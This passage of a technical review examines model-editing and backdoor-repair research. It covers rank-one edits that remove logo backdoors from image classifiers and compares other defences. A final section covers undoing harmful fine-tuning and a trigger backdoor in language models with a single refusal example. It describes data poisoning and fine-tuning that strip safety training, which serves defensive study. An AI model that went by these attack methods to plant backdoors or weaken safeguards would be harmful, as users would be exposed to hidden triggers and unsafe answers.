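For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues altered photos automatically. One program located a feature such as a wheel or a road, and another changed its appearance to one of eight styles, including wood, snow and gravel. They gave each method three or ten pairs of original and altered photos from a single class, such as cars with wooden wheels. They then tested the edited model on other photos from that class and on other classes that contained the same feature, such as scooters with wooden wheels. Some tests also used a different wood texture. They counted only photos that the model had classified correctly before the alteration,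 and accepted only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points.

With only three pairs, editing reduced errors in the other classes, often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class it was trained on, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. Using more examples, or accepting a larger loss of ordinary accuracy, often made this worse. The label is the likely reason, because the model can learn from it that wooden wheels mean "car", as with the lime in the fruit shop.

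When the researchers allowed any change to the layer's weights, instead of only a rank-one change, editing corrected significantly fewer errors, both in the class used for the edit and in other classes. They think an unrestricted edit fits the few examples too closely. Matching the whole image worked better than matching only the altered region, perhaps because the unaltered parts then act as examples of what should stay the same.

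In the large test, the researchers chose the layer and step size for both methods using 30% of the altered photos, including some from the other classes. A developer with three pairs would not have that help. The comparison between editing and fine-tuning is still fair because both methods had it, but the improvement is probably overstated. The snow test avoids this problem because the researchers reused the settings from the large test instead of tuning them on the snow photos.

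### An edit that works but spoils the translations

The same edit did more damage in a translation model. In *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) tried it on an English-to-German model trained on about 48 million sentence pairs. Their edit uses two different sentences that share a word or phrase. The model wrongly translates "yards" as "Meter" in one sentence but translates it correctly in the other. The edit makes the layer treat the first "yards" like the second.

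The edits targeted four kinds of fault. The table gives the share of test sentences that each edit corrected and the model's BLEU score afterwards. BLEU measures how closely translations match those of human translators. The unedited model scored 32.9.

| Fault | Test sentences | Corrected | BLEU after the edit | BLEU without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output unrelated to the input | 1 | 100% | 32.1 | 28.4 |
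| Output memorised from training | 10 | 80% | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| Error pattern from bad training data | 10 | 100% | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| One word translated wrongly | 10 | 20% | 32.6 | 31.2 |

The last column shows the plain rank-one edit. Raunak and Menezes found it so harmful that they added edit-dropout, which sets a random part of the edit's entries to zero. This helped a great deal, but fixing the error pattern from bad training data still lowered the BLEU score by more than three points. With at most ten test sentences per fault, the correction rates are only rough. The loss of general quality is better established because it was measured on a standard test set.

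According to the formula, the plain edit is the least disruptive change to the layer, yet deleting random parts of the edit improved the translations. A shortage of stored keys is unlikely to be the cause, because computing C from a million keys instead of 100,000 made little difference. More likely, small changes in the layer's output grew larger in later layers. Raunak and Menezes suggest taking those layers into account when computing the edit.

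The edit worked well in only a few of the model's layers, which the researchers found by trying each layer in turn.

### Using the response to the cleansed photo

Yang and colleagues apply the rank-one edit to faults a model learned in training, such as the logo backdoor. The logo photo supplies k∗ and the cleansed photo supplies v∗, so the target value already exists in the model.

This method closely resembles the one Santurkar and colleagues used to make CLIP treat the written word "iPod" as blank paper, which also took the value from a clean version of the picture. The newer method mainly adds a way to choose which layer to edit. Earlier work on image classifiers usually edited the last layer. When Yang and colleagues edited each of eight layers in turn, the best layer depended on the dataset and the fault.

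Their method for choosing a layer uses integrated gradients, a technique that divides a change in a model's prediction among the features that caused it. They gradually blend the logo photo into the cleansed photo. For each feature in a layer, they compute

contribution = (value in cleansed photo − value in logo photo) × average gradient during the blend

The gradient here is the rate at which the prediction changes with the feature. In the two-weight network above, removing the logo changes the logo feature from 1 to 0. The gradient is 5, so the logo feature contributes −5. The photo feature stays at 1 and contributes nothing.

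In every layer, the contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. Because this total is the same for every layer, the layers are on a common scale, but the total cannot show which one to edit. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply each layer's contributions by the edit direction C⁻¹ k∗ and use the overall size of the result as the layer's score. They treat this score as an estimate of how much a small edit to that layer would reduce the difference between the predictions.

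The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Measure the gap between the model's predictions for the cleansed photo and the logo photo.
2. If the gap is still too large, score every layer and select the one with the highest score.
3. Apply a rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of steps, moving its response to the logo photo towards its response to the cleansed photo.
4. Measure the new gap and the loss of overall accuracy.
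5. If the loss is within the budget, keep the edited model and return to step 2. Otherwise discard the latest edit and stop.

Rescoring the layers each time matters because an edit to one layer changes the signals in the layers after it. For backdoors, Yang and colleagues let accuracy fall by up to three percentage points and stopped once the gap was down to 0.1%. Besides the single pair, a developer needs labelled photos to measure accuracy and a set of photos to compute C.

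To check the layer scores, the researchers edited each layer of twelve models separately and compared the results. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in four of five ResNet-18 models, four of five ResNet-34 models, and one of two EfficientNet-B4 models. That is much better than choosing at random among 8 to 16 layers, though twelve models is a small sample.

### Problems with the theory

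Yang and colleagues' proofs do not establish their further claim that repairing a learned fault should take fewer examples and do less damage than adapting a model to a new setting, such as snowy roads.

Lemma 2 assumes that with m examples from the new setting, the expected squared error is at most δ/m, where δ measures how varied the setting is. It concludes that reducing the error to ε² takes at least δ/ε² examples. But an upper limit on the error can only show how many examples are enough. Suppose δ is 1 and the target error is 0.01, so that the lemma requires 100 examples. If the error actually falls as 1/m², which the assumption allows, ten examples are enough. The proof shows only that the limit doesn't guarantee success with fewer than 100 examples. The snow edit is also evidence against the lemma in practice, since it improved a model in a new setting with one artificial picture.

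Proposition 4.2 is meant to show that repair avoids this problem. It states that if training includes the cleansed pair, the mismatch between the model's features and the desired key disappears as the training error goes to zero. The proof defines the training error to include this mismatch, so the result follows immediately. The result applies only to photos in the training set, whereas a repair has to work on photos of other subjects with the logo.

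A key is outside the span of the stored keys if no weighted sum of them produces it. The part of the key outside the span is at right angles to every stored key, so changing the weights in that direction leaves the layer's output for every stored key unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue in Lemma 1 that editing such a key disrupts the stored associations, even though they show in their own proof that this part is at right angles to the stored keys.

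The lemma also has a problem with C⁻¹, because C has an inverse only if the stored keys span the whole space, and then no key can be outside their span. The proof avoids this by adding a small number, λ, to each diagonal entry of C. For example, suppose the two-weight network's stored keys include the 99 clean photos but not the logo photo, and λ is 1. The edit then changes the weights to about (−0.05, 0.05). The logo photo scores 0, as intended, and each clean photo's score moves by only 0.05. A smaller λ shrinks this shift toward zero. Editing with incomplete statistics still puts inputs missing from K at risk, because the formula does not protect them.

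According to Proposition 4.1, k∗ is always within the span in a repair. This is true by definition, because Yang and colleagues include k∗ in the stored keys. Someone adapting a model to snow could also include the key for snowy road. If C already has an inverse, this would not change the edit, because adding k∗ to the stored keys changes the length of C⁻¹ k∗ but not its direction, and the denominator in the formula cancels the change in length.

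Including other photos with the logo changes the edit and can make it worse, because the formula also protects faulty associations. Suppose the small network has a third feature, "agama", with a weight of 0, and the stored keys come from 9,800 clean photos of other animals, 100 clean photos of agamas, and 100 photos of other animals with the logo. An edit based on one agama with the logo then splits the correction about evenly between the logo and the agama. A dog with the logo still scores about 2.5 for "tench", and the score of clean agamas drops by about 2.5. If the developer computes C from the clean photos alone, with a very small λ, almost all of the correction falls on the logo.

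## How well does one cleansed image repair an image classifier?

In tests by Yang and colleagues, one cleansed pair removed nearly all of a planted backdoor from a small image classifier and barely reduced its accuracy. On a larger dataset, the repair either removed less of the backdoor or lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The tests covered only one type of backdoor, and those on skin lesions and bird photos used ten pairs instead of one.

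### Removing a backdoor

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. They blended a Firefox logo at half strength into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training photos and 0.1% of the ImageNet ones, and labeled those photos as the dataset's first class. They compared their rank-one edit with several other repairs. Neuron patching removes neurons that seem to respond to the logo. P-ClArC and A-ClArC add a module to the network to counteract an unwanted feature.

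| Repair | Cleansed examples | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 91.57% | 30.14% | 68.66% | 33.73% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Neuron patching | 20 | 89.70% | 12.19% | 65.59% | 13.81% |
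| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
| Edit of the last layer only | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Edit with layer selection | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Edit with layer selection | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

The edit with one pair left a far weaker backdoor than any other method did with twenty examples. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, a net loss of 1,140 correct answers on the 50,000 test photos. With twenty pairs, the loss was about 105 answers. Layer selection helped with both the backdoor and accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with one pair, it weakened the backdoor more than editing the last layer did, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower.

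Yang and colleagues did not retrain a model on clean data, so the table has no result for the usual remedy, but a rough estimate is possible. A CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy misclassifies 6% of photos. If it spread these errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 0.7% of photos from other classes in the attacker's class even without a backdoor. The one-pair edit leaves about twice that. The same calculation for ImageNet gives 0.03%, so most of the remaining 1.61% probably still comes from the backdoor.

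The researchers repeated the test with a Phoenix logo. One pair cut the attack success rate from 99.79% to 0.65% on CIFAR-10, but only from 78.24% to 6.15% on ImageNet. With twenty pairs, the rate fell to 1.73%. The tables give one figure per method, with no range, so it is unclear how much the result depends on which photo the developer uses.

The fine-tuning baseline is rather weak. It trains only one late layer, with a step size of 0.001, and the result depends heavily on the step size. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model, backdoored with a blended trigger, on 500 clean photos. With a step size of 0.01, attack success was still 47%. Doubling the step size cut this to 10% but lowered accuracy by another three points. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and editing, though a single photo would still be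 little data for fine-tuning.

### Logos in other positions and at other strengths

The attack success rates above were measured on photos of many subjects, so they show that a correction made on a photo of one animal works on photos of others. Yang and colleagues also tested whether it works on other versions of the logo.

The first check used a model trained on logos at four strengths, from 0.3 (faint) to 1.0 (opaque), and repaired it with one photo at a fixed strength. Before the repair, attack success was at least 95% at every strength. Afterwards it was 5.17% at strength 0.5, which seems to be the strength used in the repair photo, and between 6.84% and 7.91% at the others. The repair lowered accuracy from 92.85% to 91.21%. With neuron patching, attack success remained between 27% and 37%.

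For the second, they trained a model on logos in the four corners and the centre, then repaired it with one photo that had the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from over 99% to 6.36% in that corner. It fell to 9.24% at the top left, 9.47% in the centre and 8.95% at the bottom left. They give no result for the top right.

These figures are evidence against one narrow rule that would fit a single photo, which is to ignore whatever appears at that spot in the picture. Under that rule, the logo would still have worked in the other positions. However, the training data included every strength and position tested, so the model had probably already learned to treat all these logos as the same thing. Changing its response to one would then change its response to the rest. The tests do not show how well the repair works on a logo in a position that was absent from training.

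Even in the corner that the repair photo covers, several times more of the backdoor survived than in the main CIFAR-10 test. A more varied trigger may be harder to remove with a single edit.

### Misleading cues with correct labels

To create a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues added the Firefox logo to half of the airplane photos in the CIFAR-10 training set without changing their labels. The trained model recognised all airplanes with the logo and 94.42% of those without it. The researchers use this gap of 5.58 percentage points to measure how much the model relies on the logo. A good repair closes the gap without changing accuracy on airplanes without the logo.

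One pair reduced the gap to 1.86 points and twenty pairs reduced it to 0.12, with accuracy on plain airplanes almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on ten photos doubled the gap, because the model got worse at recognising plain airplanes and stayed nearly perfect on those with the logo. The gap alone is a poor measure, since P-ClArC left a gap of only 0.23 points but the model then recognised about 17% of airplanes, with or without the logo.

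On ImageNet, where 60% of the photos in one class had the logo, the gap fell from 10.41 points to 4.17 with one pair and 2.08 with twenty. ImageNet has only 50 test photos per class, and the researchers seem to have used 48 of them, judging by the percentages, which would make 2.08 points a single photo. The result for one pair with the Phoenix logo is hard to interpret because the table gives 93.35% accuracy without the logo and 86.42% with it, yet lists the difference as an increase.

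Yang and colleagues also do not report how often their model mistook a truck or a dog with the logo for an airplane, either before or after the edit. This gap is more serious, because that error would be worse than recognising airplanes slightly too well. Adding a pattern to many correctly labelled photos of one class is also how attackers plant a clean-label backdoor. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* tests one such attack, SIG, which adds a wave pattern to 80% of the photos in the target class. When photos of other classes were given the pattern, the model assigned 94% of them to the target class.

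They also tested a fault called feature leakage, in which a network treats an uninformative part of an image as evidence. Each image in their test set, BlockMNIST, shows a handwritten digit with an uninformative block above or below it. One pair reduced the leakage score from 3.60 to 2.42, compared with 2.93 after fine-tuning on twenty images, and accuracy stayed at about 99%. This was the best result in the comparison, but two thirds of the measured leakage remained.

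### Skin lesions

In the tests so far, the researchers planted the fault themselves. The skin-lesion photos in the ISIC collection have a real fault, because coloured patches appear beside benign lesions. Yang and colleagues cleansed photos by hand, covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same picture. They used ten pairs of original and cleansed photos.

| Repair | Examples | Overall accuracy | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Gap |
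|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Edit of the last layer only | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Edit with layer selection | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The edit almost closed the gap by lowering accuracy on photos with patches. For benign lesions with patches, the error rate tripled from 12.5% to 37.5%. Accuracy on photos without patches stayed at about 61%, when guessing between two answers would give 50%. As in the logo tests, both groups presumably contain only the class with the cue, here benign lesions, so the model never learned to recognise these lesions well, and the patches had hidden this. Removing its reliance on the patches could not teach it to recognise them.

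That may still be the right trade-off, because a model that classifies a lesion as benign because of a patch would be dangerous if someone put a patch beside a melanoma. But a clinic that wants a more accurate classifier would need more training data or a different model.

### Birds and backgrounds

Yang and colleagues' last test uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photos of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

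With ten pairs, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18% and left overall accuracy at about 87.7%. This cut errors in the worst group by 17%. Making a cleansed photo is also harder here because any photo of a bird has some background, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they made theirs.

In their table, the edit beats Group DRO, a training method for this kind of problem, which reaches only 63.60%. Sagawa and colleagues got far better results with Group DRO.

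| Study | Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (ResNet-34) | Ordinary training | 62.90% |
| | Group DRO | 63.60% |
| | Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 63.12% |
| | Edit of the last layer, 10 pairs | 66.84% |
| | Edit with layer selection, 10 pairs | 69.18% |
| Sagawa and colleagues (ResNet-50) | Ordinary training | 60.0% |
| | Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% |
| | Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 84.6% |
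| | Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% |
| | Group DRO, strong penalty and group adjustment | 90.5% |
| | Group DRO, best settings from a wider search | 91.4% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all photos, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of the worst group:

minimise the largest of (average error in group 1, …, average error in group 4)

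Training gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's error is high. But a large network can memorise every training photo. Its training error is then close to zero in all four groups, so the new objective has nothing left to improve, even though the network does badly on new photos from the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stop the network from fitting the training photos perfectly, either by penalising large network weights or by ending training early.

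They gain a few more points with an adjustment for group size. It adds C/√n to each group's error, where n is the number of photos in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 photos and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates on the small group.

The main reason for the low figure in Yang and colleagues' table is more likely to be that they ran Group DRO without strong enough measures against memorising than that they used a smaller network, because both studies start from about the same worst-group accuracy after ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same lack of effect on a dataset of celebrity faces, where Group DRO with standard settings and ordinary training both scored 41.1%. But in their study Group DRO reached 76.9% on Waterbirds even with standard settings, so something else may also have gone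 wrong in Yang and colleagues' run. Yang and colleagues give no details of how they trained their Group DRO model. The edit scores 22 points below the best figure from the original paper.

Group DRO trains the whole network and needs a label for the bird and the background in every training photo, while the edit needs ten cleansed pairs. A simpler method in the same paper draws equally often from each group during training. It needs the same labels as Group DRO and reached 88.0%.

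Yang and colleagues' comparison leaves out last-layer retraining, which takes less compute than retraining the whole network. This method leaves the network's features unchanged and retrains only the final layer, which turns features into class scores, on photos in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird. It can work if the features capture what the birds look like but the network gives the background too much weight. It needs enough photos of each combination of bird and background to balance the groups, so one corrected example is not enough. The fine-tuning baseline in the table instead changes the last convolutional layer and uses only ten examples.

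### What "one sample" leaves out

Besides the pair, a developer needs photos to compute the feature statistics and labelled photos to check that the repair doesn't reduce accuracy by more than a set limit. Yang and colleagues set this limit at three points for backdoors, five for skin lesions and seven for the planted spurious correlations.

Checking such a limit can take hundreds of labelled photos. Suppose a developer tests the model on 500 photos before and after the edit, and 5% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The measured loss in accuracy then has a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points, which is barely precise enough to enforce a three-point limit.

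Somebody must also have discovered the fault and have a photo that shows it. Yang and colleagues argue that their method makes this easier, because the developer can correct the whole image without knowing exactly which pixels form the trigger. That is true of the edit itself, which compares two complete pictures, but someone still has to produce the clean one. In the backdoor tests, the clean picture was the original photo, to which the researchers then added a logo, so the pair matched perfectly everywhere else. A developer who has only the photo with the logo would have to paint the logo out and guess what was behind it. The skin-lesion test is closer to this situation, and there the researchers used ten pairs. They name automatic diagnosis and cleansing as future work.

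They also give no running times, so their claim that the method takes less computing than retraining rests on its design. The claim is plausible because an edit changes one layer at a time and all their experiments ran on a machine with one consumer graphics card.

### Repairs that use a few clean photos

Other methods need more clean photos but don't require anyone to know the trigger. Someone who suspects that a model has a backdoor can use them with a small set of ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

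Adversarial neuron pruning looks for neurons that the backdoor depends on. It scales every neuron's signal up or down by at most 40%, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on the clean photos. In a backdoored network, most of these errors fall into the attacker's class, even though no photo has a trigger. The method then learns which neurons to remove so that the network is accurate both with and without this scaling. With 500 clean photos from CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average, and a run took about four minutes. With 50 photos, attack success stayed below 5%.

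One of these six attacks, which blends a random pattern into CIFAR-10 photos, is close to the one Yang and colleagues used, and it targets the same network, ResNet-18. Against it, pruning with 500 clean photos cut attack success from 100% to 0.46% and accuracy from 94.82% to 93.44%. The one-pair edit left slightly more of its backdoor in place but lowered accuracy by less. Yang and colleagues do not include this pruning method in their comparison, although it had been available for several years.

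*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the faulty network on clean photos, then trains the original network to match the copy's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture activates a layer. With 5% of the training data, or 2,500 photos for CIFAR-10, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 99.04% to 7.22%. With 1% of the data, it fell to 35.93%.

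Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, went furthest in reducing the number of photos. Their "one shot" is one photo per class, so ten for CIFAR-10. The method alternates between two steps. It searches for a small change to the photos that makes the network fail, as a guess at the trigger. Then it multiplies every weight in the network by a number between 0 and 1, and chooses these multipliers to minimise

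α × error on clean photos + β × error on photos with the guessed trigger + γ × sum of the multipliers

The last term pushes the multipliers towards zero, so a weight keeps its strength only if the clean photos need it.

| Method | Clean photos | Trigger known? | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit with layer selection, Yang and colleagues | 1 pair, plus photos for statistics and checking | Yes | 99.94% | 1.34% | 0.02 points |
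| Weight masking, Chai and Chen | 10 | No | 99.5% | 9.8% | 13.1 points |
| Neuron pruning | 500 | No | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.5 points |
| *Neural Attention Distillation* | 2,500 | No | 99.0% | 7.2% | 2.7 points |

The figures for the last three methods are averages over five or six attacks, and one of the attacks used to test attention distillation involved traffic signs instead of CIFAR-10. For weight masking, Chai and Chen count photos that already belong to the attacker's class, so a ten-class model with no backdoor would still score about 10%. By their measure, the method's score of 9.8% means it removed all five backdoors completely.

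With ten photos, the repair lowered accuracy from about 88% to 75% on average, and from 89% to 68% in one test on MobileNet, a smaller network. With 500 photos, accuracy on ResNet-18 fell by only about three points. Neuron pruning worked poorly when Chai and Chen tried it with the same ten photos, leaving attack success rates between 14% and 76%.

Ten ordinary photos can remove a backdoor nobody has identified, but they seriously damage the model. Five hundred avoid most of that damage. The image pair in Yang and colleagues' method is as effective as several hundred photos because it shows where the fault is. A developer needs a few hundred labelled photos to check the edit anyway, so the practical difference between the two approaches is mainly whether anyone has found the trigger.

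### Harder backdoors

Yang and colleagues chose the blend attack because it strongly affects the model's predictions, and they expect their method to work on stealthier attacks too. There is some evidence that the blend attack is a demanding test, since the blended pattern resisted ordinary fine-tuning best of the six attacks in the neuron-pruning experiments.

But success against one trigger is weak evidence of success against others. *Neural Attention Distillation* retrained backdoored models on photos that contained the trigger but had the right labels, which is much like fine-tuning on a generous supply of corrected examples. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to under 5% for a simple patch, but worked much less well against a clean-label attack that also distorts the training photos. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every photo. A rank-one edit changes a layer's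 response along a single direction, so a pair that shows one of these triggers may reveal little about the rest.

Newer comparisons suggest that defences tuned on older attacks often work poorly. *NT-ML* (2025) tests several defences with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. With 1%, neuron pruning left attack success at around 80% for Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack. Even with 10%, most defences only brought attack success below 40%. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) counts a defence as successful if attack success is 20% or lower. Fine-tuning on twenty photos would have met that threshold on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

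The amount of clean data that researchers assume is available has not fallen much either. The defences in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) need between 0.2% and 10% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is between 100 and 5,000 photos. One exception is the method in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), which works about equally well with different amounts of clean data. It cut the success rate of a simple patch backdoor from 87% to 1.5% and lowered accuracy by one point. Against a blended trigger, it left a success rate of 9.5% and lowered accuracy by almost 14 points.

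Cleaning the training data doesn't fully stop these attacks either. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 using similarity to a set of verified examples. In tests of four clean-label attacks that each poisoned 1% of the training data, accuracy stayed above 92%, but attack success was still 13% for Narcissus and between 27% and 46% for the other three. A rival method, FLARE, had lower attack success on those three, but its accuracy across all four attacks was only 46% to 55%.

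## Can one example of refusal restore a language model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can make a language model more likely to answer harmful requests, and *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the training data is harmless. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.5% of harmful test requests before it was fine-tuned to summarise chat conversations, and with 30.9% afterwards.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for Llama and claims that a single example of refusal undoes the damage. Two other research groups later tried the method and got much weaker results.

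### Ten updates on one refusal

The example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, with a two-sentence reply that declines to help. Zhang and colleagues train the damaged model on it for ten epochs, or passes through the data, which means ten weight updates because there is only one example.

They then test the model on 330 other harmful requests and use a classifier to judge its answers. The attack success rate here is the share of requests the model complies with. The table shows this rate for three open models that the researchers had damaged by fine-tuning them on 100 or 1,000 harmful answers.

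| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

A score of zero on 330 requests is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. All three models also refused more often after the repair than they did before the harmful training. The repair therefore does more than reverse that training, and it may also make the models refuse requests they should answer.

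The models kept the useful skills they had learned in fine-tuning. Llama scored 97.3 on writing database queries after training on a mixture of queries and 100 harmful examples, and 97.1 after the repair. Its accuracy on school maths problems, after similar training, was 84.7% both before and after the repair.

The repair also worked on a backdoor. The researchers trained Llama to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and it did so 92.7% of the time. The single refusal example cut this rate to zero, even though it did not contain the trigger. In another test, the harmful training data included a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair, but this did not change the result for Llama.

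OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 96.4% to 0.0%. This repair used ten training examples because the researchers could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's online service, which requires at least ten.

To compare computing time, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless database queries, which raised attack success from zero to 15.4%. Their repair brought it back to zero and added 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute on one graphics chip. Seven other methods added between 0.04 and 2.45 GPU-hours. The slowest, STAR-DSS, also brought attack success to zero and barely lowered task performance. The fastest, Antidote, left attack success at 10.8% and lowered the score on database queries by seven points.

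### Choosing the refusal

The example came from a pool of 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each with a refusal written by Llama 2. To choose among them, the researchers look for the example that, after training on it, minimises

(difference from the original model on harmful requests) + (difference from the fine-tuned model on useful tasks)

The difference measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next words are. The full formula also has a penalty term that keeps the calculation stable.

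Selecting the example uses the original safe model, a set of harmful requests and data from the useful task, so the method needs more than "a single instance". A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has all of these. The 0.02 GPU-hours seem to cover only the repair and not the search for the example, but the company need not repeat the search for each customer, since the researchers used the same example on every model.

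They also repaired Llama 2 with refusals on other topics. Before the repair, its attack success rate was 95.2%.

| Topic of the single refusal | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|
| General (three examples) | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
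| Hate and violence | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Even the least effective example removed most of the harmful answers, so the effect of training on a refusal carries over from one topic to others. But a model trained on the malware example would still comply with one harmful request in six.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general refusals work best. This fits two of their general examples, which ask how to do something harmful or how to cause damage. Their main example fits less well, because a question about bypassing security checks is roughly as specific as one about malware. The wording may matter as much as the topic. The researchers also give only one result per example, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

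They also selected examples from three existing safety datasets. In the one from Anthropic's data, the user asks to hear something bad and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. This is hardly a refusal, yet it brought Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 to zero, and Mistral to 19.6%. The researchers argue that the refusal's meaning matters, not its wording. But the Anthropic example suggests that any short reply that gives the user nothing may be enough.

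### A few directions in the weights

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the way a refusal changes the weights. For each layer, the gradient is a matrix with one entry per weight. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of rank-one matrices:

gradient = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ, called singular values, give the size of each term, with the largest first. If the first few terms make up nearly the whole sum, the gradient lies close to a low-rank subspace, which is a small set of directions out of the thousands that the layer has. The share contained in the first k terms is

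share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²)

For refusals, the first 20 terms contain 86% of the gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

The researchers then check whether different refusals use the same directions. They compare the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient over the whole pool:

overlap = ‖Uᵀ Ū‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

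The columns of U are the vectors u for the single refusal, and the columns of Ū are those for the average. The double bars mean that all entries of the product are squared and added up. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies inside the other, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. For two single directions, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so an overlap of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

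The question about security checks had an overlap of 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.88 in Llama 3.1, 0.91 in Mistral and 0.94 in Qwen. The lowest overlap for any of the three general refusals was 0.75. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one refusal changes the weights in much the same way as a large batch would. They add that harmful training changes the weights in nearly the opposite direction, which would explain why so little safety training cancels it.

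The argument is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. Each token in a training text adds one rank-one matrix to a layer's gradient, so the gradient from a 40-token text has rank at most 40, whether or not the text is a refusal. The researchers' table covers only refusals. To show that low rank is related to safety, they would need to compare refusals with other short texts.

The overlap measure also ignores whether two gradients point the same way. A gradient and its exact opposite lie along the same line, so their overlap is 1. To show that refusals push against harmful training, the researchers would have to report the angle between the two changes, which they don't. They also don't report the overlap for the malware refusal. If it were clearly lower than for the general refusals, that would be good evidence that overlap determines how well a repair works.

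An experiment with direct edits is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues changed the damaged weights using only the leading terms of the refusal gradient, and about 20 terms were enough to restore the model's refusals. Multiplying this change by less than 0.8 left many harmful answers, while factors between 1.0 and 1.2 worked well. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests, so performance on the useful task fell quickly.

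The model probably applies the refusal to harmful requests and not to database queries because it never lost the ability to tell them apart. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals. After harmful fine-tuning, the probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In this respect, the damaged model resembles the lizard classifier, which already contained the right response.

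### A theorem about training speed

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about their repair. It concerns the loss, the training error that each update tries to reduce. If the updates are small enough, then

remaining loss after an update ≤ (1 − μη) × remaining loss before it

Here η is the step size, and μ describes how steeply the loss falls when it is still far from its minimum. It follows that the number of updates needed is at most about

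r × (ℓ/μ) × ln(starting loss / target loss)

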